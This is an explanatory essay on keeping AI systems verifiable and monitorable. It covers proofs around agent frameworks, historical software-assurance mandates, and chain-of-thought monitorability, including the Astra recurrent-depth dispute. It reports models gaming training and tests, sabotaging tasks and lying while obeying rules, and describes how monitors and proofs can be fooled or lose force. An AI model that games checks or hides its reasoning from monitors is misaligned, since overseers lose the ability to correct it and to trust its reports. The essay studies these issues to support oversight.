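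Honesty raises the same problems, and a dishonest AI can easily satisfy rules meant to stand in for it. If every sentence had to match an approved record, an AI selling a used car could say that the car passed inspection in March and omit that its brakes failed in April. The harder the AI tries to make the sale, the more likely it is to find such gaps. Making proofs a hundred times easier to produce would achieve little for these properties.

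### A proof around an unverified model

*Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) verifies the agentic framework, the software that receives a model's requests and carries them out. This avoids the difficulties of proving anything about the model itself. The proof allows for the model making any request at all, so it holds even if the model is deceptive or much more capable than expected.

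The tank controller could work the same way. A few lines of ordinary code between the neural network and the valve could block commands to open the valve when the gauge reads 9 bar or more. The pressure would then stay below 9.8 bar whatever the network outputs, and nobody would have to examine the network.

In symbols, let s be the state of the framework, a the action the model requests, e the effect the framework produces and s′ the next state. A safety policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is true when the effect is allowed. Moon and Varshney prove it in two stages:

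1. They show that a simplified version of the framework obeys the policy for every possible sequence of requests.
2. They show that each step of the detailed program corresponds to a step of the simplified version with the same request, and that the policy carries over from one to the other.

It follows by induction from the starting state that the detailed program always obeys the policy. If the model outputs a forbidden request, the framework does nothing.

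They applied the method to PocketFlow, a very small agentic framework, with an interface that allowed four types of action. The policy lets an agent read files in only one folder, use only approved tools and take a limited number of steps. AI models wrote the specifications and proofs. Each of four runs used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, so even at $25 per million tokens, the most expensive run would have cost $85.

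The guarantee holds only if every effect passes through the verified framework. If an agent can reach the internet by another route, such as a flaw in the operating system or a setup mistake like those in Anthropic's hacking tests, the proof does not cover that route. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running the framework inside a sandbox.

The method also works best with a short list of precisely defined actions. If one of the actions is "run any command on this computer", the proof guarantees almost nothing, but coding agents are useful largely because they can do this. Even narrow actions can do harm. An agent limited to payments below $500 to approved suppliers can still pay the wrong supplier $499. Moon and Varshney say the method does not cover truthfulness or manipulation, so an agent could follow every rule while lying to its user.

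Their experiment also exposed a problem with AI-written specifications. One of the two sample agents looked up documents before answering, and the standard template for safety properties did not fit this behavior. When the AI writing the specification could see the agent's code, it left the relevant part of the record empty. A rule such as "every recorded payment is below $500" is automatically true if nothing records payments. The empty specification passed all three quality checks, and the checker accepted the proof.

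When the agent's code was hidden from the AI that wrote the safety property, the AI adapted another part of the template to describe what the agent did, which avoided the empty rule in this case. But the two researchers concluded they needed a further check to catch such gaps. The experiment was small, but it shows that a developer can obtain a valid proof that provides no protection, perhaps without noticing.

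### Where proof can compete

The case for proof is now strongest for infrastructure such as kernels, firewalls and the frameworks around AI agents. Suppose a grid operator wants a verified firewall with 500 functions. At $52 per function, the first proofs cost $26,000. If 50 updates a year each affect 20 functions, redoing those proofs costs another $52,000. If an engineer spends a year writing and checking the specification, that adds $200,000. The first year then costs $278,000, most of it for the specification.

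If a verified firewall lowers the yearly chance of a $50 million attack from 2 percent to 1 percent, it saves $500,000 a year on average and is worth buying. A small online shop with $1 million at stake would save only $10,000. So verified infrastructure is now competitive for buyers with a lot to lose, but still uncompetitive for most ordinary software.

A mandate would make sense where an attack mainly harms people other than the buyer. It would also disrupt products fairly little, because a verified firewall replaces one part of a system and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. Expert opinion gives some support to prioritizing formal verification. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research, whose answers ranked formal verification of security properties ninth in importance.

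Other verified machines could block particular harms without restricting AI itself. Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area. Such chips could help enforce a compute cap.

Proofs might also make agreements easier to enforce, because rivals can check each other's proofs without trusting each other. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this with nuclear treaties that depended on verification. But a developer could show inspectors a valid proof for one system and run another. As Ammann notes, anyone relying on a proof needs good reason to believe it applies to the system in question, so inspectors would still need access to the hardware.

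Controllers with proofs of safety are competitive in some applications but not in others. Engineers routinely write specifications for automatic controllers and have built usable world models for aircraft and parts of self-driving cars. Neural networks make the proofs harder, but AI can search for a certificate, a formula that proves safety by assigning a number to every state of the system. The number must be negative when the system starts, positive in every dangerous state, and unable to rise past zero as the system runs. Finding such a formula may take a lot of computation, but checking it is much easier.

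The remaining disadvantage is that a system must act cautiously enough for its guarantee to hold. A tank controller with a good world model gives up little of the tank's capacity, but a car on a city street has to allow for people stepping out from behind parked vehicles. If someone could appear 5 meters ahead, and the car needs half a second to react before braking hard, it can guarantee to stop in time only below about 20 kilometers per hour. Customers would prefer a faster car without that guarantee. A mandate could keep such cars off the market, but everyone would then have to accept slower traffic.

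A fully verified general AI is a different case because nobody can yet build one at any price. More money would buy more proofs, but nobody has a specification of acceptable behavior across everything such an AI might do, or a world model good enough to check the AI against. A long lead over competitors would not remove this difficulty. A law that permitted only fully verified general AI would therefore ban general AI until someone could build a verified one, and legislators should judge the law as a ban.

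## Two earlier mandates for costly software assurance

A law requiring verified kernels or firewalls would have precedents. In the 1980s, the US Defense Department tried to create a market for highly secure operating systems whose designs came with mathematical proofs. Few customers bought them, and manufacturers stopped building them. Aviation regulators also require very expensive software assurance, and aircraft makers have paid for it for decades.

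### The Orange Book

Military computers became harder to protect in the 1960s, when several people began to use one machine at once. A computer might hold top-secret files while someone with a lower clearance was using it. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes a 1972 panel that told the US Air Force that no existing system could securely serve users with different clearances, and that the resulting inefficiency was costing the Air Force $100 million a year. In 1967, Bernard Peters of the National Security Agency (NSA) had guessed that security would add comparatively little to the cost of an operating system, with a properly designed one probably costing at most 10 percent more than a minimally acceptable one.

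The government first paid contractors to build secure systems. In the late 1970s, it decided instead to publish criteria and let computer companies build products that met them. The Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book for the color of its cover, came out in 1983. A new center inside the NSA judged which class each product had reached. Manufacturers paid to develop the products, and the government paid to evaluate them (Chokhani, 1992).

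| Class | What the system needed |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing beyond minimal protection |
| C1 | Users can decide who may read or change their files |
| C2 | Finer control over access, and a record of what each user did |
| B1 | Secrecy labels on files, with rules that users can't override |
| B2 | A clearly documented formal model of the security rules |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design fits the model |
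| A1 | Formal methods, including an approved automated tool, to show that the design fits the model |

From B1 upward, the system enforced secrecy whether or not its users agreed. An officer could not share a top-secret file with an uncleared colleague, and a program could not copy the contents into a file that the colleague could read.

Even A1 required a proof only about the design, not the code. Fewer than 200 specialists could verify code, at a rate of perhaps two to six lines a day each. At that rate, one specialist would have needed 33 to 100 years to verify 50,000 lines. Robert Boyer and J Moore, experts on automated proof, called the compromise a "travesty of mathematical proof", because a program can depart from a sound design. Peter Neumann, another computer scientist, defended it. He thought that proofs about code were worthless if the design was wrong, and that by the time anyone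 had proved a whole system secure, its maker would be selling a version three or four releases later.

The center expected demand to lead companies to seek higher ratings. Lipner (2015) recalls in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* that the center's staff thought of B1 as "training wheels" for companies that would soon compete at B2 and above.

### The VAX security kernel

Digital Equipment, then a leading American computer maker, sought the highest rating, A1. In 1981, it conceived a security kernel for its VAX computers, a layer of software beneath the operating systems that would keep users with different clearances apart. A prototype was running by 1984, and full trials with outside users began in late 1989. By then the kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements. Its builders called the trials highly successful and believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating, although they never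 completed the formal description of its design.

Digital cancelled the kernel in 1990 and never put it on sale. Lipner, the manager who made the decision, said there were not enough buyers. American export controls on B3 and A1 systems would probably have blocked many sales, even to close NATO allies. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the usual way of connecting computers in an office, and potential customers complained. The VAX model it ran on had become slow and expensive compared with newer ones. Many customers were also replacing shared computers with a workstation on each desk, which made the original problem less pressing. Digital had plans to address these problems but doubted that sales would ever cover the cost.

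Lipner had his own decision to defend, and some of his colleagues thought there were enough potential users. But Honeywell, another computer maker, had a similar experience with SCOMP, the first system to reach A1. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 of them and never broke even. When it planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would add at most 5 percent to the market for a B3 system, so the company dropped the formal work.

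MacKenzie and Pottinger describe a vicious circle. Building a secure system and having it evaluated took years, so the product was expensive and out of date when it reached the market. Blacker, a set of devices for protecting a military network, earned its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Government buyers would ask for high security, then waive the requirement and buy something newer and cheaper. Low sales then raised the price further. For example, if an A1 system cost an extra $10 million to develop, each buyer's share would be about $333,000 with 30 buyers, compared with $10,000 with 1,000 buyers.

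The evaluators also held back tools that might have made proofs cheaper. Companies had to use verification programs that the center had approved, and their developers had to convert them to run on Multics, an aging shared system, just as other programmers were moving to workstations. Approved tools then became subject to export controls. Stephen Walker, who had launched the government's evaluation strategy, complained that the agency was killing technologies it should have promoted.

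### C2 by 1992

By 1990, only two general-purpose operating systems had completed evaluations at B2 or above. The government had already lowered its target in 1987, when a policy required agencies that processed national security information to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92".

This worked better, though somewhat late. Companies completed 20 evaluations from 1984 to 1990 and 56 in the next eight years, with a peak of 17 in 1994. Of the 76 evaluations, 60 were at C2 or B1 and only four were at A1. Some products had several evaluations, so the number of products was smaller.

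A company could add C2 to the standard product it sold to everyone. Lipner notes that agencies then complied almost by default, because it was hard to buy a commercial operating system without a C2 evaluation. An A1 system was a separate product, and customers outside the military had little use for it. Banks worried more about people altering data than about people reading it, and had no system of secrecy labels. Even the armed forces found the labels awkward. In one naval experiment, an email system based on the standard secrecy model was almost unusable.

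Even C2 could require trading performance for security. IBM expected its security product RACF to reach C2, but in 1984 it received only C1, probably because it did not ensure that new files were free of data left over from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the system too much, although a competing product included it and earned C2.

Other disputes arose because the criteria were vague. Evaluators and manufacturers posted more than 2,500 entries to an online forum about what the Orange Book meant. One defined "security relevant" as anything the evaluators felt might be relevant. Manufacturers hired people to write design documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the programmers.

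The ratings were also a poor guide to security in use. In 1996, the C2 rating of Microsoft's Windows NT applied only to a computer with no network connection and its floppy drives disabled. By the late 1990s, independent researchers were finding many flaws in commercial software, which showed clearly that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. Evaluation still continued under other criteria. Smith, who worked for the security company Secure Computing, counted 242 evaluated products on American, British and Australian lists by 1999. In 2014, the American successor to the NSA center concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems did not improve security enough to justify their cost.

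Lipner thinks the Orange Book did more harm than good, mainly because the government was too small a customer to change how companies built their products. He leaves open whether companies would have added the C2 features anyway.

### Software in aircraft

An American airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before an airline can carry passengers in it. For the software, the FAA accepts evidence that the maker followed DO-178C, a standard published by RTCA, a body with members from industry and government. DO-178C replaced DO-178B, from 1992, in 2011, and European regulators accept an equivalent text. A maker may propose another way to show that its software is safe, but hardly any do. The arrangement combines a legal mandate for safe aircraft with an industry norm for software, which the industry's own engineers helped write.

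How much work the maker must do depends on what would happen if the software failed:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives in DO-178C | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition within every decision |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
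| C | Major, with a significant loss of safety margin | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set coverage |
| E | None | 0 | No set coverage |

At level A, the maker must trace every requirement to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. It must remove or justify any code that serves no requirement. Someone other than the person who did the work must carry out many of the checks.

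The rule about testing every condition is the best-known part of level A. Suppose an aircraft allows reverse thrust if its left and right wheels are both on the ground, or if a mechanic has switched on a test mode. Three yes-or-no conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough:

| Test | Left wheels down | Right wheels down | Test mode on | Reverse thrust allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
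| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the left wheels, so they show that the left wheels affect the decision. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the right wheels, and tests 3 and 4 for the test mode. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests, far fewer than its 1,024 possible combinations.

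Regulators assess how carefully a company developed its software because nobody can measure the software's failure rate directly. A catastrophic failure is supposed to happen less than once in a billion flight hours, and a single test system would take about 114,000 years to run that long. A supplement to DO-178C lets makers replace some tests with mathematical proofs, though Level A does not require them to use proofs.

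Makers rarely publish their certification costs. Consultants have estimated that certification adds about 25 to 150 percent to the cost of ordinary commercial development. The higher figures are more typical of inexperienced teams. These estimates are rough, and the consultants sell help with certification.

Aircraft makers pay for software assurance because they can't sell an airliner without a certificate and their rivals face the same expense. They can also spread the expense over many aircraft. A maker that spends an extra $10 million on a flight-control program and sells 1,000 aircraft adds $10,000 to the cost of each, which is trivial for a product that costs tens of millions of dollars.

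### What certification missed in the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a flight-control function called MCAS received false readings from one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

The code met its requirements. Boeing had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as a "major" failure, two steps below catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would recognize and correct the problem within seconds. Boeing also let the function rely on one sensor at a time. More thorough testing would only have confirmed that the code met these requirements. The pressure tank's proof would fail in a fire for the same reason.

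The mandate also left Boeing with reasons to economize. Boeing was hurrying to compete with a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the expense of simulator training for pilots who already flew older 737s. DO-178C requires less work on software whose failure is rated less serious, and the manufacturer makes the first assessment of that seriousness. The FAA had delegated much of its review to Boeing's own employees. A mandate can stop a company from selling uncertified software but may still leave it with a motive to understate the danger.

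Regulators let the aircraft keep flying after the first crash, even though an FAA analysis that December estimated that about 15 more fatal crashes could occur over the life of the fleet without a fix. They grounded it worldwide within days of the second crash. The FAA kept it grounded for 20 months, and Boeing's direct costs came to roughly $20 billion.

These accidents are still not evidence that DO-178 fails at its own task, because as far as the public record shows, no fatal airliner crash has resulted from certified code that departed from its requirements. Backup systems and trained pilots deserve some of the credit, so the record does not show how much the standard itself contributes.

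### Why one mandate held

| | Orange Book | DO-178B and DO-178C |
|---|---|---|
| Could makers sell uncertified rivals? | Yes, to private buyers and often to agencies that waived the higher classes | Not for use in a certified airliner |
| Who paid? | Makers for development and the government for evaluation, with few buyers at the top classes | Makers, who pass the cost to airlines and passengers |
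| How fast did the technology change? | Products could become outdated before their evaluation ended | Aircraft designs stay in service for decades |
| How clearly could people see a failure? | Poorly, since a spy can copy a file without leaving a trace | Clearly, since investigators examine crashes and publish their findings |

Two cases are too few to establish which difference mattered most. The evaluation fee was evidently not the obstacle, since the government paid it and few companies tried for the higher classes anyway. Buyers' ability to choose something else probably mattered more. An agency could waive its A1 requirement and get a newer computer for less money, whereas an airline has no such choice. Any harm from the weaker security was also hard to see. The contrast between A1 and C2 also suggests that a weak mandate can succeed if companies can meet it with their ordinary products,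 though it may then achieve little.

### The same conditions in general-purpose AI

The leading AI developers could afford certification because, like aircraft makers, they can spread a fixed cost over many sales. If certifying a model cost $500 million and 100 million people paid to use the model, the cost would be $5 per person. A small company with 100,000 customers would have to charge each of them $5,000, and a developer that gives its model away would have no sales from which to recover the cost. A costly mandate would therefore favor the largest companies, as certification probably does in aviation.

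Uncertified rivals are a bigger problem. At the end of 2026, most countries let companies sell a general-purpose model without any certificate comparable to an airliner's. A government could require one, but the rule would be harder to enforce than one about aircraft, because officials can ground an airliner when it lands, while people can use a foreign AI model over the internet or download one and run it at home. A government that only set conditions for its own purchases would be repeating the Orange Book's approach, and would have even less influence if private customers made up most of the market.

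AI products also change quickly, more like the computers of the 1980s than like aircraft. If a developer releases a new model every four months and certification takes a year, the certified model is three releases behind the newest one when it goes on sale. Proofs now take far less time to write than they did for SCOMP, but evaluators would still need time to study the specification. When an aircraft maker changes one function, it can analyze what the change affects and repeat only the affected certification work. But further training can alter every weight in a neural network, so the earlier evidence may no longer apply to any part of it.

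Some AI failures, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, are as visible as a plane crash, but others are harder to notice. Anthropic took about seven months to find one of the incidents in its own hacking tests, and slightly bad advice to millions of people might never be noticed. Aviation also improved by learning from accidents that each killed at most a few hundred people. Regulators can't rely on learning that way from an AI failure if society might not recover from it.

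Level A would make little sense for a general-purpose model, even with strict enforcement and slower progress. If someone could write an adequate specification, engineers would still have to identify the code that meets each requirement, and no particular weight in a neural network corresponds to "do not deceive the user". The test rule would also lose its value, because the program that runs a neural network is fairly short and consists mostly of multiplication and addition. A few tests could exercise every condition in it while revealing almost nothing about what the model has learned. The ordinary code around a model, such as a sandbox or an agentic framework, is much closer to the kind of software DO-178C was written for.

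## Readable reasoning and the attempt to keep it by common agreement

Nobody knows how to certify what a neural network has learned, but people can read some of its reasoning. The leading AI models write their chains of thought in fairly ordinary language, which a person or a second AI can check for signs of trouble. Developers adopted this design because it made models much better at hard problems, so at first they got the safety benefit without any sacrifice. Coordination should be easier here than for boxed oracles or fully verified AI, because developers only have to keep a design they already use.

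Readable reasoning is very useful for detecting and investigating misbehavior by AI models. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that exploited flaws in their training or sabotaged a task often wrote down what they were doing, in phrases such as "Let's hack". Researchers who investigated the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI, thinks hidden reasoning would have greatly undermined the investigation (quoted in the essay *astra is hard to monitor*).

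### Why models write things down

A transformer produces text one token at a time. For each token, it passes numbers up through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer works on the results of the layers below. Results from a high layer can return to a low layer only if the model writes them out as a token and reads that token as new input, so a long calculation has to pass through the text.

Suppose each of a model's 100 layers can do one step of a calculation, and a problem needs 1,000 steps done in order. The model needs at least ten passes through its layers, so it has to write down at least nine intermediate results before the answer. Real layers don't each do exactly one step, but the limit works the same way.

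This explains why models must write something, but not why people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues think people can understand it because models first learn language from human text and tend to keep using words as people do. They also warn that a chain of thought shows only part of a model's reasoning. Some harmful acts need little reasoning, so a model may carry them out without writing anything revealing.

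In latent reasoning, the model feeds its internal numbers straight back in as the next input instead of choosing a token, so it doesn't need to write. These numbers can hold far more information than a token. With a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 17 bits, while an internal state of 2,048 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, has room for almost 33,000. No model would use all that room, but the difference shows why researchers expect latent reasoning to be more efficient than writing.

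Recurrent depth is a milder change. The model runs its input through some of its layers several times before it writes each token. It still writes a chain of thought, but it can do more computation between tokens.

### Counting the hidden steps

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure how much unreadable reasoning a design allows. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of simple operations that a model can perform without producing anything readable along the way.

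In symbols, let f be the calculation between one readable point and the next, and let C be any circuit of reasonable size that performs it. Then

Depth(f) = the minimum, over all such circuits C, of the longest path through C

The opaque serial depth of the whole system is the largest such value anywhere in it. Finding the true minimum is usually impractical, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper limit from one circuit they know works. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. For example, adding four numbers takes two steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs and then add the two sums.

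Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | Apply a simple function | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9. For Google's Gemma 3 models, with the longest input each accepts, the upper limit on depth is 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. The largest has about 27 times as many parameters but is only 2.6 times as deep, so developers can make standard models much bigger without allowing much more hidden reasoning.

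Other designs grow much faster. Below, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the number of values in the internal state and N the number of latent reasoning steps.

| Design | Opaque serial depth grows roughly with |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes hidden results from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent chain of thought | L × N × (log T + log D) |
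| Unreadable memory that lasts between conversations | No fixed limit |

If the largest Gemma 3 model took 1,000 latent steps before it wrote anything, the upper limit would rise from 11,662 to about 11.7 million.

The measure depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, offer a stricter standard from Redwood Research. A step counts as readable if it produces text, or something similar such as code, and the model first learned to produce that kind of output by imitating material people can understand. Later training doesn't change whether a step counts as readable, even if it makes the text hard to follow. A developer can therefore calculate the depth from the planned design alone, before training begins.

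Redwood Research gives a rough formula for a standard transformer:

L × (4 × log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

A model with 60 layers, 8,192 values in its internal state and 131,072 tokens has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Running all 60 layers twice gives 10,320, the same as an ordinary model with 120 layers, but the developer stores only half as many layers. Running them ten times gives 51,600. Recurrent depth can therefore be nearly harmless or a major change, depending on the number of repetitions. The deepest open model with a readable chain of thought had a depth of less than 17,000.

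A new architecture does not necessarily make a model's reasoning harder to read. Diffusion models draft many tokens at once and revise them over several steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that if people can read each draft, the opaque depth is only that of a single revision, though the drafts may not lay out the reasoning as a chain of thought does. Google DeepMind later found that one such model, DiffusionGemma, was about as monitorable as the company's more conventional Gemma 4. A ban on every unfamiliar architecture would have excluded a design that seems to do little harm to monitoring.

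### What readable reasoning costs

The monitorability tax is the extra cost or lost performance of keeping a model monitorable. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes an attempt to measure part of it. The researchers first built 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. In one, a model gets a coding task it can't complete honestly, so it must have cheated if its program passes the tests. A second AI then reads the model's chain of thought and judges whether it cheated.

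*Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper on this work by Guan, Wang and colleagues, scores a monitor by multiplying how often it detects the behavior when present by how often it correctly finds nothing when the behavior is absent. A monitor that detects 90 percent of the cheating and clears 95 percent of the honest work scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855. Random guessing scores 0.25. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did far better than those that saw only actions and final answers, and longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor.

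To find the tax, OpenAI trained a family of models, varying the computation used in initial training by a factor of about 100. It then trained them all with reinforcement learning on the same math, science and coding problems. The researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models that performed equally well. A smaller model that reasoned at length could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor.

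This took more computation, which a developer could instead have spent on longer reasoning by the larger model. That model would then have performed slightly better but been much harder to monitor. The tax is therefore either more computation for the same performance or slightly worse performance for the same computation.

A hypothetical case illustrates the tradeoff. A large model costs 10 cents per 1,000 tokens and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens. A small one costs 2 cents per 1,000 tokens but needs 8,000. Using the small model therefore costs 16 cents instead of 10, a tax of 60 percent, and gives the monitor eight times as much to read. Even if the small model writes twice as fast, the customer waits four times as long. OpenAI left waiting time out of its comparison, trained each model only once, and tested performance on problems much like those in training.

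More importantly, every model in the experiment wrote out its reasoning. The results therefore show the disadvantage of choosing a smaller model that writes more, but not how much a developer would lose by refusing to use latent reasoning. There is very little evidence about that loss. Oscar Delaney, a policy researcher, asked an informal sample of technical AI safety specialists how much more efficient latent reasoning would be by the time AI matched people at most work. The median guess was ten times, but the answers varied enormously. Nobody can measure the gain properly until a latent reasoning model outperforms the best models with readable reasoning.

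Better training might reduce the competitive disadvantage of keeping reasoning readable. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This stage improved monitorability in all three test models whose chains of thought had become less informative, and it also helped models without this problem. The method doesn't reward a model for satisfying a particular monitor, since such a reward could teach the model to look harmless. It is unclear whether the method would work as well on the largest commercial models.

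### Three ways to keep it

Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), treat the choice of architecture as a coordination problem, since a rival could drop readable reasoning and offer the same performance for less. They compare the tax that developers would pay with the benefit to society, and consider three mechanisms:

| Mechanism | When it fits | How it could work |
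|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | The tax is fairly low | Companies all commit to monitorable models |
| Domestic policy | The tax is too high for companies to accept voluntarily | A law requires monitorability, or the government buys only monitorable models |
| International agreement | Developers might move abroad, or foreign rivals might overtake them | Countries such as the United States and China agree to similar rules |

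As in the earlier example of the two developers, which mechanism can work depends on the cost of the safer design. Readable reasoning is unusual because nobody knows how high that cost is. Suppose a developer spends $5 billion a year running its models. If latent reasoning were 1.1 times as efficient, switching would save about $450 million a year, which a company might give up to avoid a scandal or keep its ability to find faults. If it were ten times as efficient, switching would save $4.5 billion a year, and few boards would give that up to keep a voluntary promise.

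Whatever the size of the tax, Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability evaluations, governments prepare ways to verify compliance, and outside researchers look for ways to monitor the next generation of architectures in case the present ones are replaced.

Delaney had doubts when the paper came out. Some text from OpenAI's o3 was already hard to decipher, although o3 did not use latent reasoning, so avoiding latent reasoning might not be enough to keep reasoning readable. Delaney guessed that latent reasoning would probably win out if it was more than about three times as efficient. A temporary agreement could also backfire. If developers held back for several years while their computing power grew, and the agreement then collapsed, they would all apply that power to the new architecture at once, and AI could suddenly become much more capable and much less readable.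 Delaney still leaned toward preserving readable reasoning but was far from certain.

### Two sets of recommendations

The best-known attempt at a voluntary norm was the July 2025 paper by Korbak and colleagues. Its 41 authors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, as well as Greenblatt and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They wrote as individuals, so the paper didn't bind their employers.

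The paper's recommendations were modest. Developers should create tests of monitorability, publish the results and take them into account when deciding what to train or release. A developer considering an architecture without a monitorable chain of thought "might consider whether to proceed" and, if it released the model, record the decision in the system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks. The paper even allowed that a small loss of monitorability could be worthwhile if it made a model much better behaved.

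On January 27, 2026, an industry body that the leading developers had set up went a little further. Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends four norms:

- Develop and publish monitorability evaluations.
- All else equal, don't train chains of thought to "look nice".
- All else equal, prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, until other ways of inspecting a model give similar insight.
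- Treat monitorability as a key safety feature when choosing algorithms, data and architectures.

As an example of the last norm, the brief says a developer might turn down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much harder to read. It gives no guidance for the more difficult case, in which a change makes the model much more capable and its reasoning slightly harder to read. It also says that other considerations may override several of its recommendations.

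Developers followed some of this advice. OpenAI released most of the test data from its 2025 study, along with code for calculating the score, in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The release was cheap and helped OpenAI's rivals as well as its own reputation, whereas following the norm on architecture could cost a company money.

### The dispute over Astra

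On September 1, 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that OpenAI had used a new technique, recurrent depth, in its forthcoming model Astra, and that such models would reveal less of their reasoning. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) says the report relied on an anonymous source who knew about Astra's development. "Neuralese" is a nickname for reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read.

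OpenAI had a commercial reason to use recurrent depth. The method can reduce the computing power a model needs for each request, and many businesses were complaining at the time about the price of the best models (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"*).

Greenblatt wrote that the news "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". The report suggested that OpenAI had limited the amount of recurrence, and Greenblatt accepted that Astra would probably still depend partly on written reasoning. The greater fear was that once a company had made recurrence work, it could add more repetitions until the model hardly needed to write at all. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Several other specialists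 told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about rivals copying the technique and taking it further.

Pachocki replied about four hours after the story appeared. He wrote that the depth of the computation in OpenAI's current leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", which came out in 2023. He said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from starting a race toward AI that nobody could monitor. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence.

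That reply reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the effects of AI, said it was great news that the increase in depth seemed minor. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not very worried about a model with twice as many effective layers as GPT-4, but he thought the risk of a gradual move toward many repetitions was very serious. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is nowhere near a latent chain of thought, which could multiply depth by a thousand.

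Still, a factor of two matters. Redwood Research estimates that doubling depth through repetition is equivalent to years of growth in standard models. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's architecture, so outsiders could neither check the comparison nor quantify it. They had to trust a company that had disclosed its use of the technique only after a leak.

Some people at OpenAI rejected the principle itself. Joshua Achiam argued that readable chains of thought were always too fragile to support long-term safety, and that nobody should coordinate around a technique so likely to fail. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that eventual failure is a poor reason to break something useful before a replacement exists. Shavit's argument seems stronger for the near term, since even Achiam thought the effort to protect the chain of thought had been worthwhile. But it doesn't justify accepting a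 very large competitive disadvantage for a method that may last only a year or two more.

### Monitorability fell anyway

Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessors. The system card, as quoted in *astra is hard to monitor*, reports lower monitorability on OpenAI's standard tests and says that further falls of this size would soon make the company much less confident in its monitoring. OpenAI's researchers said that its monitors for deployed models, which read actions as well as reasoning, still worked reliably.

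One warning sign was controllability, which is how well a model can shape its chain of thought on request. Low values are reassuring, because a chain of thought that the model can't easily control is more likely to be informative. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* had reported that this ability was low across the leading models. These are the later figures for chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens:

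| Model | Successful control |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra could also do more without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute estimated that, with no chain of thought, Astra could solve math problems that take a person about half an hour. The institute warned that the estimate might be too high, because Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

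OpenAI attributed the fall in monitorability mainly to greater intelligence and said the architecture had little effect. *astra is hard to monitor* casts doubt on this, because the drop was larger than earlier trends would predict. Redwood Research thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant cause. Outsiders can't settle the matter because they can't train versions of Astra with and without recurrence and compare them.

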